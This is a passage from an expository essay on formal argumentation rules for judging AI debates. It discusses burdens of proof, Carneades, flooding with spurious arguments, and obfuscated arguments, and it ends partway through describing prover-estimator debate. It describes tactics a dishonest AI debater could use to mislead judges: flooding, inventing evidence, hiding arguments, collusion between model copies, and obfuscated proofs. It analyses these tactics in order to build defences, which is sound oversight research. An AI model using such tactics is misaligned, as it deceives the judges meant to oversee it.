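Modgil states a theorem that connects this rule to the semantics, applied to every argument that can be built from what the debaters have asserted. If both debaters have played perfectly, a move that makes a claim is winning exactly when the semantics accepts an argument for that claim. Perfect play means that they have made every argument that they could build from the collected statements and that the rules allowed. It doesn't require knowledge of the world, so two perfect debaters who don't know about the calibration problem won't mention it.

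Prakken uses a dispute with three moves to show why the condition is necessary. One debater makes argument A, the opponent replies with B, and the first debater answers with C. The premises of A and C together allow an argument D that defeats A, but nobody makes it. For example, A might be that the town should close the bridge this spring because traffic can use Mill Lane. The opponent objects that Mill Lane is too narrow for buses, and the first debater replies that the town will shut the lane all spring to widen it. This answers the objection, but it also means that traffic can't use the lane. If the opponent doesn't notice, A stays in, even though the first debater's own statements refute it.

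Real debaters will miss some arguments of this kind, and a turn limit will stop them from making others. Prakken (2001), in *Relating Protocols for Dynamic Dispute with Logics for Defeasible Argumentation*, defines two guarantees that a debate's rules might offer. The rules are sound if the proponent wins only when the opening argument is provable from what the debaters have said. They are fair if, once the opening argument is provable, the proponent can win any continuation in which nobody adds information.

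The Mill Lane debate shows how an overlooked argument makes the rules unsound, and a turn limit can also make them unfair. Suppose both sides accept an inspection file from the start, and it contains both the remark about paint and the ultrasound result. One debater argues for closing the bridge, the other cites the remark about paint, and the turn limit ends the debate before the first can reply. The first debater loses even though the file supports closing the bridge. Allowing only one reply to each move is also risky, because a debater who chooses the wrong reply can't go back and try another.

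A judge could fill some of these gaps by working out the missing arguments itself. Prakken's 2001 paper allows for a range of policies, from counting only the arguments the debaters made to counting everything that follows from their premises. It notes that some civil courts disregard arguments that the parties could have made but didn't. The case for counting everything is stronger in AI debate, where the aim is a true answer. But a program can find the hidden argument about Mill Lane only if someone has translated the debate into a logic the program can reason with.

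If the debaters don't play perfectly, the status rule still gives every finite debate exactly one current winner, but it no longer guarantees that the winner's claim is acceptable given everything both sides said.

### Who has to prove what

Legal systems have detailed rules about who loses when a question stays open. Prakken and Sartor's *A Logical Analysis of Burdens of Proof* distinguishes the burden of production from the burden of persuasion. A party with the burden of production must offer some evidence on a point, though the evidence can be weak. A party with the burden of persuasion loses the point if the judge or jury is still unconvinced at the end.

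In a murder trial, the prosecution has to produce evidence that the accused intentionally killed the victim. An accused who claims self-defence has to produce some evidence of it, because the prosecution doesn't have to anticipate every possible defence. The prosecution then has to persuade the court that the killing was not in self-defence. In a civil dispute over a contract, by contrast, a defendant who says she was insane when she accepted the offer has to both produce evidence of her insanity and persuade the court of it.

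The law assigns both of these burdens, and they do not shift between the sides. Prakken and Sartor also describe a tactical burden, which falls on whichever side would probably lose if the proceedings stopped now. It can shift any number of times, as it did with every move in the exchange about the cracks and the paint. In effect, the status rule tracks this burden.

The grounded rule places the burden of persuasion on an argument's proponent, who has to defeat every attacker outright to get the argument accepted. The opponent only has to raise one attack that the proponent can't clearly defeat. If the ultrasound result and the calibration objection attack each other, the claim that the town should close the bridge fails. A town that would rather close a safe bridge than keep a dangerous one open might want the opposite default. It could have the debaters argue over the claim that the bridge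 is safe, and close the bridge unless that claim is accepted.

Prakken and Sartor represent the standard of proof by changing the direction of the attacks. Suppose the judge finds the ultrasound result slightly more credible than the calibration objection. Under the balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard, this advantage is enough, so the ultrasound result defeats the objection and the bridge closes. Under proof beyond reasonable doubt, the criminal standard, it isn't enough, so the two arguments defeat each other and the case for closing the bridge fails.

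### Proof standards in Carneades

*The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof* (Gordon, Prakken and Walton, 2007) describes a program that allows a different standard of proof for each statement. Its graphs contain both statements and arguments, and each argument is for or against a statement. An argument is defensible if all its premises hold. Users can rank some arguments above others. A statement is acceptable if it meets its standard.

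The murder trial shows how the standards differ. One witness testifies that the victim attacked the accused with a knife, which supports self-defence. Another testifies that the accused had time to run away, which counts against it. Both arguments are defensible. The table shows whether the program accepts that the accused acted in self-defence.

| Standard | What the statement needs | Neither witness ranked higher | First witness ranked higher |
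|---|---|---|---|
| Scintilla of evidence | At least one defensible argument for it | Accepted | Accepted |
| Best argument | A defensible argument for it that outranks every defensible argument against it | Not accepted | Accepted |
| Dialectical validity | At least one defensible argument for it and none against it | Not accepted | Not accepted |

Gordon and colleagues use these witnesses to compare two kinds of trial. In a civil case the defendant has to prove self-defence, so the plea fails if neither witness is more convincing. In a criminal case the prosecution has to disprove it, so the plea succeeds unless the argument against it is stronger. The graph is the same in both trials. Gordon and colleagues don't claim that any of their three standards adequately models the legal ones. Someone also still has to rank the witnesses, and in a criminal trial the jury does this.

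Carneades also lets its users decide, for each premise, which side is worse off if neither side addresses it. An ordinary premise needs support even if nobody questions it. An assumption holds until someone questions it, and then it needs support. An exception defeats an argument only if someone shows that the exception applies.

In the bridge debate, these types lead to different verdicts when nobody mentions calibration. If "the device was calibrated" is an ordinary premise, the ultrasound argument fails until its author produces the calibration record. If it is an assumption, the argument stands, but the opponent can suspend it by asking about the record. If "the device was uncalibrated" is an exception, the argument stands until the opponent produces evidence of the fault.

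Exceptions also limit filibustering, because an exception has no effect unless the debater who raises it supports it. For example, when an argument relies on an expert, Gordon and colleagues let the opponent demand the evidence behind the expert's opinion without giving a reason, but require an opponent who calls the expert unreliable to support the charge. They assign the burden of production to the side with better access to the evidence. By that principle, a debater who cites an ultrasound reading should have to produce the calibration record. The principle is less helpful when neither debater can find the flaw in an argument.

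### Doubting an argument that nobody attacked

In Carneades, someone has to decide before the debate which premises need support. *Arguing with Doubt* (Müller, 2024) takes a more general approach and drops the requirement that a reader of the debate accept every unattacked argument. A reader who doubts that the cracks reach the steel can decline to accept the ultrasound result without claiming that the steel is sound. In most semantics, a reader can express that position only by inventing a counterargument.

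Müller's proposal also gives support a clearer purpose. It lets people doubt an unattacked argument, so the debater who cites the ultrasound result has a reason to add the calibration record before anyone objects. If everyone had to accept unattacked arguments, there would be no point in offering evidence for them.

The disadvantage for a formal judge is that the graph alone no longer determines the verdict. Two readers can reach different conclusions from the same graph if one doubts the ultrasound result and the other accepts it. This is less of a problem for Müller, who wants to help people check whether their own position in a debate is coherent. He also describes a version in which some statements are "contestable", meaning that everyone has to accept them unless an argument attacks them. A judge could treat statements that a program has checked, such as quotations from the inspection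 report, as contestable and leave the rest open to doubt, but someone would then have to decide which doubts count.

### Dropped arguments

In some forms of competitive debating, including American policy debate, judges commonly treat an argument as conceded if the other side fails to answer it, or "drops" it. The convention is reasonable when both teams know about it, have equal speaking time, and have trained to note down everything the other side says, because silence is then more likely to be a choice. The convention also rewards a team for making more arguments than its opponents have time to answer.

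In competitive debating, an unanswered argument counts as conceded, which resembles the grounded rule, but a concession need not decide the debate. A team can concede that closing the bridge would cost money and still win by showing that people would die if it stayed open. In a Dung graph, an unanswered attack on the main claim defeats it, however minor the objection. Whoever builds the graph must therefore decide whether the cost of closing the bridge is a reason to reject the claim or only a drawback.

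Some courts have a similar rule, which Prakken and Sartor call a burden of contesting. They report that under Dutch and Italian civil procedure, a judge must accept a factual claim that the other party doesn't contest, even without evidence. Gordon and colleagues describe Dutch law a little differently. In their example, a plaintiff says that the defendant accepted his offer, and the defendant's silence settles the matter only after the plaintiff has produced evidence, such as witness statements. Requiring evidence first seems better for AI debate, because otherwise a debater could win a point by making an unsupported claim that the opponent overlooks.

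A judge can also ask an AI debater about arguments it left unanswered. At the end of a debate, a program could list these arguments and require the debater to concede or answer those that affect the verdict. It would find them by deleting each unanswered argument in turn and recomputing the verdict. In the three-argument bridge debate, deleting the ultrasound result reverses the verdict, so the program would ask about that result. The program should also try deleting several arguments together, because when two objections are each enough to defeat a claim, deleting only one leaves the verdict unchanged.

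This procedure deals with silence caused by irrelevance or a lack of turns, and it gives the opponent a second chance to notice what it overlooked. But if the opponent does answer, that answer is itself unanswered, so the other side needs a chance to reply or someone has to check it.

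## Flooding a debate with spurious arguments

Suppose the side that wants the bridge open answers the ultrasound result with thirty objections at once, most of them nonsense. This is flooding, adding many weak or spurious arguments so that their number changes the verdict or exhausts the opponent. The opponent might overlook one of the thirty, and a single unanswered attack can decide a debate. Answering them all might use up the turns the opponent needs for its own case. Under some semantics, even refuted objections keep weakening a claim, so enough of them can defeat it.

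Spurious arguments can affect the outcome because a semantics treats every attack in the graph as genuine. *Rashomon Memory* (Sadowski and Chudziak, 2026) describes a system in which language models interpret the same business event from different points of view, such as risk or client relations, and attack one another's interpretations. The program that then applies the grounded rule "performs no reasoning about the content of the attacks". Under such a rule, an attack on the ultrasound result from "The mayor owns a boat" counts for as much as one from a real calibration fault.

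### Ten refuted objections

Under the grounded rule, the number of attacks on a claim doesn't matter as long as each one has a good answer. If ten objections attack a claim and an unattacked reply defeats each of them, the first pass returns the ten replies and the second adds the claim. If one objection has no reply, the claim is rejected. A debater who has a 95% chance of answering each objection, independently of the others, will answer all of them about 60% of the time if there are ten, but only about 21% of the time if there are thirty.

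The h-categoriser, an older gradual semantics that GRASP extends, works differently. An unattacked argument has strength 1, and in general

strength = 1 / (1 + total strength of the attackers)

One unanswered attacker cuts a claim's strength from 1 to 0.5. If someone refutes that attacker, its strength falls to 0.5 and the claim's recovers to 0.67. But ten attackers, each refuted once, have a total strength of 5, which reduces the claim's strength to 0.17. Ten refuted attackers therefore weaken the claim more than one unanswered attacker does. To bring the claim back to 0.5, its side would need nine replies to each attacker, or 90 in total.

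The table compares five rules. Every base score is 0.5 under DF-QuAD and Quadratic Energy, and GRASP uses its default settings with every attack at full strength.

| Attacks on the claim | Grounded | h-categoriser | DF-QuAD | Quadratic Energy | GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Accepted | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| One, unanswered | Rejected | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Ten, each answered once | Accepted | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 1.17 |

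GRASP resists flooding because it credits a claim for every reply that defends it. This credit grows with each refuted objection, so a debater has even more reason to plant weak objections to its own claim.

Spurious arguments would probably have base scores below 0.5, but enough of them can still change the verdict. Suppose a claim has a base score of 0.5 and one supporter of strength 0.9. Under DF-QuAD, its strength is 0.95 if nothing attacks it. Twenty-one attackers of strength 0.1 have a combined force of 0.891, and 22 have a combined force of 0.902. With 22, the attackers together outweigh the supporter and the claim's strength falls just below 0.5, so the claim loses if the threshold is 0.5.

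Replies make flooding harder here. If each attacker starts at 0.1, the flood needs 45 attackers when each faces a reply of strength 0.5, and 230 when the replies have strength 0.9. The attacking force also can't exceed 1, so the claim can't fall below 0.45. Quadratic Energy instead adds up the attackers' strengths, so ten unanswered attackers of strength 0.1 are enough to outweigh the supporter, and 22 reduce the claim to 0.19.

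### Whether numbers should count

These results depend on how a semantics weighs the number of attackers against their strength. Research on ranking arguments distinguishes three approaches. Under quality precedence, an argument ranks higher than another if its strongest attacker is weaker, however many attackers it has. Under cardinality precedence, the argument with fewer attackers ranks higher, however strong they are. The h-categoriser and DF-QuAD compromise by allowing compensation, which means several weak attackers can have the same effect as one strong attacker. The grounded rule is closest to quality precedence, since one accepted attacker is enough to defeat a claim and rejected attackers have no effect, however many there are.

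Quality precedence would prevent a debater from winning by numbers alone. If the h-categoriser counted only the strongest attacker, ten refuted objections would leave the claim at 0.67, the same as one would. Misra and colleagues tested a somewhat similar rule on their artificial graphs, and it did worse than every other method, violating 29.0% of the ranking requirements. But their rule used the weight of the strongest attack and ignored the attacker's strength, so it couldn't account for replies, and its result is weak evidence about a rule that can.

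There is also a good reason to let the number of attackers count against a claim. DF-QuAD combines attackers with the formula for the probability that at least one of several independent events occurs. If a claim faces 22 unrelated doubts, each with a one-in-ten chance of being fatal, the chance that at least one is fatal is 90%. If the 22 doubts are rewordings of a single doubt, the chance is still only 10%. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so whoever builds the graph has to merge the rewordings first.

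### What a single extra argument can do

A losing debater may need only one spurious argument to avoid defeat. In the three-argument bridge debate, the side that wants the bridge open loses under the grounded rule. If it adds an argument, however weak, that attacks c and is attacked by c, the result becomes undecided. The other side then has to find an argument that defeats the new one, and the losing side can respond by adding another spurious argument.

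The h-categoriser is less affected in this case, lowering the claim's strength only from 0.67 to 0.62. Sadowski and Chudziak's system responds to a deadlock by showing the user all the conflicting interpretations. That is sensible for an adviser, but a judge that does the same rewards the losing side for creating the deadlock.

Cayrol, Dupin de Saint-Cyr and Lagasquie-Schiex (2010), in *Change in Abstract Argumentation Frameworks*, classify the effects that a new argument can have on the extensions. Four of their categories are easy to see under the grounded rule:

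- The change is destructive if nothing remains accepted, as when the newcomer and c attack each other.
- It is altering if the number of extensions stays the same but some old extension isn't contained in any new one. An unanswered attack from d on c does this by replacing {a, c} with {b, d}.
- It is conservative if the extensions stay exactly as they were, as when the newcomer attacks only a, and c defeats it.
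- It is decisive if there is now exactly one extension with something in it, where before there were several extensions or nothing was accepted. An unattacked argument against d would do this when c and d are deadlocked.

Cayrol and colleagues suggest that debaters could use such knowledge to choose their arguments. One of their examples shows a weakness of preferred semantics as a judge. Arguments A and B attack each other, so the preferred extensions are {A} and {B}. Someone then adds an argument Z that attacks A and is attacked by B. Now the only preferred extension is {B}. Z isn't in it, but adding Z has broken the tie, because only B could defend A against Z, and B attacks A. The grounded extension is empty both before and after the change, so this tactic doesn't work under grounded semantics.

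Research on enforcement examines which verdicts someone could bring about by adding arguments. Under the grounded rule, they could bring about nearly any verdict if the new arguments may attack anything. For any set of arguments that don't attack one another, they can add one unattacked argument that attacks every attacker of the set. The first pass accepts the new argument, and the whole set is accepted by the second pass because the new argument defends all of it. The claim "All the other side's evidence is forged" would be enough if the graph recorded its attacks on the other side's arguments and nobody replied.

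### Hiding, padding and inventing arguments

A rule for judging debates is strategy-proof if each debater does best by presenting all its arguments, whatever the others do. *Mechanism Design for Abstract Argumentation* (Rahwan and Larson, 2008) was the first paper to determine when this holds for the grounded rule. It assumes that debaters submit their arguments simultaneously and that each wants as many of its own accepted as possible. Under these assumptions, the grounded rule is strategy-proof only for graphs of certain shapes.

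A judge who counts each side's accepted arguments, as in the simplest version of Ruiz-Dolz and colleagues' method, gives debaters a reason to maximize that number. They can easily raise it by adding harmless remarks that nobody bothers to attack.

Usually a debater cares about one main claim. Rahwan, Larson and Tohmé give an example of this case in *A Characterisation of Strategy-Proofness for Grounded Argumentation Semantics*. It has the same shape as the bridge graph, where d attacks c, c attacks b, and b attacks a. Suppose the debater who wants the bridge closed knows that the ultrasound device was uncalibrated. If it reveals this, the grounded extension is {b, d} and it loses. If it withholds this and the others present b and c, the extension is {a, c} and it wins.

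Rahwan and colleagues prove that hiding arguments never helps a debater if none of its own arguments attacks its main claim, directly or indirectly. An indirect attack is a chain with an odd number of arrows, such as the three-arrow chain from d to a. They add the debater's arguments one at a time and show that no addition can remove the main claim from the grounded extension. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the debater also had an unanswerable argument against b, it could admit the calibration fault and still win.

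This is reassuring about concealment but not about flooding. If adding an argument can never turn a debater's win into a loss, the debater can add spurious arguments without risk, and may benefit if the opponent overlooks one.

The theorem also doesn't cover invented arguments, because it assumes a verifier who can check whether a debater has some plausible evidence for each argument and who expels anyone caught making one up. Without the verifier, the conclusion fails. Suppose the debater who wants the bridge open has only argument b, and c defeats it. None of the debater's arguments attacks its main claim, so the condition holds. But if the debater invents the calibration fault and nobody answers, b wins. Rahwan and colleagues also analyse debaters who can lie. A formal judge of AI debates would need a result for that case, since a language model can produce objections without any evidence.

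Maher (2020), in *Corruption and Audit in Strategic Argumentation*, studies a game in which players take turns adding arguments to a common pool. Each player has a private stock of arguments and may add several in one turn. A player who can't get ahead on their turn loses. Maher proves that whenever a move contains more arguments than the player needs to get ahead, some smaller selection from it is at least as good, because the player can keep the surplus in reserve. Playing the surplus early can hurt the player, since one of those arguments may attack a reply the player needs later.

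Several features of the game make this true. A player can answer any number of arguments in one turn, and play continues until someone has no winning move. Each player's stock of arguments is fixed, so neither can invent new ones. The players also aim at acceptance, which, unlike strength in the h-categoriser, doesn't depend on the number of refuted attacks. Flooding is a danger in AI debates because some or all of these conditions fail there.

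The theorem still suggests a rule for judges: refuse any turn that contains more arguments than the debater needs to get ahead. A program could check a turn of ten arguments by recomputing the verdict for each of the 1,023 smaller selections. The rule doesn't disadvantage an honest player in Maher's game, but in a debate with a turn limit, an honest debater may never get to use the arguments it held back. The rule also allows a spurious attack if one is all the debater needs.

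Maher's main concern is collusion, where the players agree in advance who will win. A player might make a surplus argument in order to lose, which is conceivable between two copies of the same model. If surplus arguments are banned, disguising collusion is computationally harder than playing honestly, under standard assumptions. This result concerns the hardest cases as graphs grow, so it may give little protection in a debate of twenty arguments. No standard of play can rule out collusion entirely, because a player with two legitimate objections, one that wins and one that loses, can choose the one that loses.

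### Limits, fees and checks

Limiting the number of arguments is the simplest defence, but it can make the side with the better case lose. In one of Maher's examples, the proponent answers two objections with one reply each, and the opponent defeats both replies with one argument. The proponent has a better reply to each objection but must make both in the same turn to get ahead, so it loses if the rules allow only one argument per turn.

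Requiring each side to use as few arguments as possible can also harm an honest debater. In another of Maher's examples, the opponent can attack two arguments either with one argument that attacks both or with two separate ones. The proponent has an answer that defeats the single argument but not the pair. A rule that favours the smallest number would force the opponent to use the single argument and lose.

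A looser limit of five objections helps only partly. Under the h-categoriser, five refuted objections still reduce a claim's strength from 1 to 0.29. The limit also prevents an honest debater from making a sixth good point. Kovařík and Carey found the same difficulty when an answer depends on more facts than the honest side has time to reveal.

A judge could instead deduct a penalty from the debater's reward for each argument. If winning is worth 1, losing is worth 0 and the penalty is 0.05, a spurious objection with a 10% chance of changing the result is still worth making. The penalty would have to be above 0.1 to deter it. The honest debater who has to show that all twenty bolts are sound would then give up more than 2 in penalties, over twice the reward for winning. Waiving the penalty for accepted arguments would help that debater, but the grounded rule also accepts a spurious argument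 that nobody answers. Adding the penalty to the opponent's reward would at least keep the game zero-sum and compensate the side that has to reply.

Another defence is to ignore arguments below a minimum base score. A minimum of 0.2 would remove the 22 attackers of strength 0.1. But if the debater who made them could reword them to score 0.2, 11 would be enough to outweigh the supporter of strength 0.9. The scores usually come from a language model, so a trained debater would have a reason to learn which wordings raise them. The rule would also discard the whole case of an honest debater who relies on many small, independent doubts, even if those doubts are serious when taken together.

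Checking every attack addresses the problem more directly, since it stops the semantics from counting spurious attacks as genuine. How well this works depends on the checker's error rate. If a checker wrongly passes 10% of spurious attacks, and its errors are independent, at least one of 22 will get through 90% of the time. To keep that chance to 5%, the checker could pass only about one spurious attack in 430. It will also reject some of honest debaters' good arguments, and those with the most arguments will lose the most.

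A random check with a heavy penalty might work better against a large flood. Suppose a debater submits 30 arguments, 22 of them spurious, and a person examines three at random. The chance of finding at least one spurious argument is about 99%, so flooding would be a poor strategy if the debater then had to forfeit. This penalty is similar to the expulsion that Rahwan and colleagues assume.

Checking three arguments at random would miss a single spurious argument among thirty 90% of the time, so the person should also examine any argument whose removal would change the verdict. The person must also judge accurately. If they mistook 10% of genuine arguments for spurious ones, an honest debater would forfeit 27% of its debates after three random checks.

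### Following one line of argument

Irving and colleagues' original proposal avoids much of the problem because the debaters follow a single line of argument, as Alice and Bob did in the holiday debate. A debater who uses its turn for a spurious objection gives up the chance to make a better one.

In the game that Jha and colleagues describe, perfect play along a single line of argument gives the same verdict as applying the grounded rule to the whole graph. This is because the opponent picks its best objection, and if that one fails, the others would have failed too.

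The two methods differ when debaters make mistakes. Suppose a sound claim faces ten objections and its proponent has a 95% chance of answering each one. A judge who evaluates the whole graph upholds the claim only if the proponent answers all ten, which happens 60% of the time. A judge who follows one line of argument upholds it about 95% of the time, or somewhat less if the opponent can tell which objection is hardest to answer.

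Following a single line of argument puts a debater at a disadvantage when their good points add up. In the DF-QuAD example, a claim with a supporter of strength 0.9 and 22 attackers of strength 0.1 ends just below 0.5 if the judge counts every argument, but at 0.9 if the debate follows only one of the attackers. If the 22 attackers are genuine and independent objections, following only one hides a serious problem with the claim.

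A debater could bundle the doubts into one argument that together they make the claim unlikely, and let the opponent choose which part to dispute. This works in Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate because a debater who states a total can be held to counts for the two halves that add up to it. Reasons have no comparable sum, so the opponent could refute the weakest doubt and leave the judge unsure how much the remaining doubts weaken the claim.

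An honest debater can also lose because of an unlucky choice. In Maher's example with a limit of one argument per turn, the proponent had two possible replies to each objection, one of which the opponent could later defeat. The proponent couldn't see the opponent's private arguments, so it couldn't tell which reply was safer. Letting debaters go back and try a second reply would fix this, but a dishonest debater could use this option to prolong the debate.

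Following a single line of argument seems best when one flaw settles the question, as in a mathematical proof. If the answer depends on accumulated evidence, the judge needs more of the argument graph and must rely on checks and limits to keep out spurious arguments.

### Experiments with injected noise

Experiments on flooding are scarce. The closest is by Jin and Shin (2026) on *ARBITRA*, a system that reads reports on cyberattacks and identifies the attackers' techniques from a standard catalogue. Three specially trained language models read each report and propose techniques. If all three propose a technique, the system accepts it. Otherwise, they argue for and against it, another model scores the arguments, and DF-QuAD computes the strength of the claim that the technique is present, starting from 0.5.

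The arguments are sometimes false. In one report, a model argued that there was no evidence of a technique the attackers had in fact used. Another model attacked this argument with evidence from the text, and the claim ended with a strength of 0.912.

Jin and Shin tested the system's robustness by altering 31 reports in several ways. In one test they inserted plausible but false statements about techniques, and in another they mixed in passages from unrelated reports. The table shows precision, the percentage of reported techniques that were correct, for ARBITRA and for GPT-5.5 reading the report alone.

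| Report | ARBITRA | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.2 | 33.5 |
| With false statements | 66.2 | 26.6 |
| With unrelated passages | 65.7 | 27.8 |

Jin and Shin emphasise relative losses. False statements reduced ARBITRA's precision by 8.3% and GPT-5.5's by 20.6%. But ARBITRA's initial precision was more than twice GPT-5.5's, so the same drop in percentage points is a smaller relative loss for ARBITRA. In percentage points, false statements reduced ARBITRA's precision by 6.0 and GPT-5.5's by 6.9, while unrelated passages reduced them by 6.5 and 5.7.

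The training also explains much of the difference. In a third test, Jin and Shin reworded the descriptions of real techniques. Averaged over all three tests, ARBITRA lost 7.0% of its precision, GPT-5.5 lost 14.0%, and one of the three trained models working alone lost 7.5%. The formal rule may still have helped in another way, since with the trained models, argument followed by DF-QuAD had a better F1 score than asking a single model to verify each disputed technique, on both the original and the altered reports.

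The experiment put noise into the source text, where the models could recognise and reject it before writing any arguments, whereas flooding puts spurious attacks into the graph itself. Misra and colleagues allowed weak, random attacks in some of their artificial graphs, but they didn't compare results with and without them, so the effect of these attacks is unknown.

Holistic model judges have a related weakness, since a debater may sway their verdicts by writing more. Misra and colleagues list verbosity among the features that may influence such judges. A formal rule's result depends on how many arguments the graph builder finds in a text, not on the text's length as such. Under DF-QuAD, one attacker of strength 0.5 reduces a claim from 0.5 to 0.25. If the builder divides the same passage into five attackers of strength 0.5, the claim falls to about 0.02. A model that reads the whole passage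 could at least detect that the five points are the same.

Researchers could easily compare the two weaknesses directly by taking debates with known answers, adding five, ten or twenty spurious objections to the losing side's arguments, and counting how often each judge changes its verdict. They should include some objections that repeat one another and some that the other side has already refuted, because the semantics differ most in how they treat these.

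## Arguments whose flaw nobody can locate

The defences against flooding assume that anyone who examines a spurious argument can see its flaw, but this is not true of obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is long and contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly locate, even when both know that the conclusion is false. With enough turns, an opponent can refute a flood of separate arguments one by one, but nearly every step of an obfuscated argument is true, so extra turns help only if there are enough to check almost every step.

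### Debates about physics problems

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described tests of debate with human debaters and judges, using physics problems that were too hard for the judges. To qualify, a judge had to answer five critical-reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easier physics problem wrong.

At first the dishonest debaters relied on familiar tricks, such as evading questions or using an ambiguous phrase and deciding later what it meant. To stop these tricks, the researchers required debaters to state definite claims and object to each other's, and the debate continued on one disputed claim at a time. To deal with ambiguity, they let a debater question an opponent's teammate who had seen only the earlier part of the debate, and then point out any inconsistency.

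These rules didn't stop another tactic, in which the dishonest debater supported a wrong answer with a large tree of plausible subclaims. The published examples concern an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Finding the mistake seemed to require checking every claim, and at the early branches it was unclear which half of the argument contained it. Barnes and Christiano believed they could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying.

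The experiments provide examples but no win rates. When a reader asked whether other experts could find the flaws, the answer was that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments therefore show that skilled people can use the tactic, but not how often it would succeed.

### Knowing that a step is wrong without knowing which

Suppose the bridge is unsafe and a dishonest debater has to argue that it is safe. It makes two claims:

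1. The main weld is sound.
2. If the main weld is sound, the bridge is safe.

Together these claims imply that the bridge is safe. It isn't, so one of them must be false. If the weld is sound, the second claim is false. If the weld isn't sound, the first is false and the second counts as true, because logicians count an "if" statement as true whenever its condition is false. The opponent may know that the bridge is unsafe because its deck has been sinking since spring. But if the opponent has no idea whether the weld is sound, it can't say which claim to reject.

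The example follows a construction in formal logic that Barnes and Christiano describe. The dishonest debater can support each claim with two more in the same way, giving four claims, exactly one of which is false. After seven rounds of splitting, there are 128 claims and still only one is false, so each is more than 99% likely to be true.

The method is looser in ordinary language. The debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if its answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if its answer is wrong, then argues that the subclaim supports the answer. After repeating this many times, the debater has either reached a true claim or collected enough false assumptions to defend almost anything.

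The number RSA-2048 is a simpler example. Fast tests show that it isn't prime, but nobody knows its factors. A dishonest debater who says it is prime can choose a number X and claim that RSA-2048 has no factor below X and none above it. An honest debater knows that one of these claims is false. If it could always tell which one, it could keep narrowing the range until it found a factor, but factoring a number this large is believed to be infeasible. In Irving and colleagues' prime-counting debate, Bob could always identify the wrong half-count only because the theory assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

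### What a formal judge does with the argument

Suppose the honest debater answers the 128-step argument by saying that one of the steps must be wrong, though it can't identify which one. Whoever builds the graph has to decide whether this reply counts as an attack.

The reply contradicts no particular premise, conclusion or inference, so it isn't an attack under ASPIC+. If the builder draws no arrow, nothing attacks the argument and the grounded rule accepts it by default. If the builder draws one, the reply defeats the argument, but it would also defeat any sound argument of 128 steps. A debater with a sound argument could invite the opponent to check any step, but so could a debater with an obfuscated one, and a check of ten random steps would miss the false step 92% of the time.

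The honest debater could instead argue against the conclusion, using the sinking deck as evidence. The two conclusions contradict each other, so the arguments attack each other and the grounded extension is empty. A preference for the shorter argument would break the tie, but not always in the honest debater's favour. Honest arguments were also long in Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, where two of the partial examples already had about 30 claims each with less than half of the tree filled in.

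Suppose a sound argument of 128 steps faces the reply that one step is wrong, and in another debate an obfuscated argument with the same structure faces the same reply. The two graphs match node for node and arrow for arrow. Since a semantics computes its verdict from the graph, it must accept both arguments, reject both or leave both undecided.

Base scores could separate them only if whoever sets the scores can distinguish a step that is certainly true from one that is 99.2% likely. In the honest physics arguments, the widest disagreement over a final claim was between about 100% and 96%. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side, which Barnes and Christiano consider an unreasonable demand.

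The honest debater could also argue that the other side's argument is of a suspicious kind. This might work for RSA-2048, because a judge can learn that factoring is much harder than testing whether a number is prime. The suspicion is more difficult to convey when it comes from experience. After solving hundreds of similar problems, a physicist may feel that an approach is needlessly messy but have no step-by-step reason to give the judge.

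### One hundred steps at 99%

Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 steps, all of which must be right, and each is 99% likely to be right. If the steps are independent, the chance that all are right is 0.99¹⁰⁰, about 37%. A rule that scores an argument by its weakest step would still score this one at 99%.

The philosopher John Pollock used the weakest-step principle in his theory of reasoning, and ASPIC+ includes it as one way to rank conflicting arguments. Another option in ASPIC+ compares only the last uncertain inferences, which ignores most of a long argument. These rankings decide which attacks succeed, so they make no difference to an argument that nobody attacks. When two arguments conflict, the weakest-step principle can favour the worse one. It ranks an argument with 100 steps at 99% each above one with ten steps at 98% each, although multiplying the steps' probabilities gives 37%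 for the first and 82% for the second.

The principle has some merit because it doesn't penalise debaters for spelling out their reasoning. If a judge scores every plausible step at 99% and multiplies the scores, dividing a ten-step argument into 100 smaller steps reduces its overall score from 90% to 37% without making the argument any worse.

DF-QuAD can give very different answers depending on how the builder draws the graph. If the builder draws the 100 steps as supporters of strength 0.99 each, the claim's strength rises almost to 1, because the rule treats each supporter as a separate reason. The builder could instead give the claim a base score of 1 and add one attacker of strength 0.01 per step to represent the possibility that the step is wrong. The attackers' combined strength is 0.63, which lowers the claim's strength to 0.37.

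None of these figures is right for an obfuscated argument. If exactly one of the 100 steps is wrong, and each is equally likely to be the wrong one, then each step is 99% likely to be right, but the chance that all of them are right is zero. The steps aren't independent, since if the first 99 are right, the last must be wrong. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem when they scored debaters' estimates. They solved it by having debaters estimate each claim on the assumption that the earlier answers were correct. An honest debater can then express what it knows, but a dishonest one can give the same estimates for a sound argument.

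### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a format in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and defends her answer. Bob, the estimator, only estimates probabilities.

Bob first estimates the probability that the answer is yes. A program draws yes or no at random with that probability, and Alice gets a very small reward if the draw matches her answer. Each round then goes as follows:

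1. Alice says whether Bob's estimate for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
2. She breaks the claim into subclaims. A rule known to both sides, such as a majority vote, determines whether the claim is true given which subclaims are true.
3. Bob estimates the probability of each subclaim in turn. The program uses each estimate to draw true or false, and Bob can take the earlier draws into account. The program then applies the rule to the draws, which gives a result of 1 (true) or 0 (false).
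4. If Alice said "too low", she receives the result minus Bob's estimate for the current claim. If she said "too high", she receives the estimate minus the result. If she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob's payoff is always the opposite of hers.
5. Alice picks a subclaim to be the current claim in the next round.

In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draws. The payoffs grow by a fixed factor each round, so a debater loses more by being caught late than it can gain by lying early.

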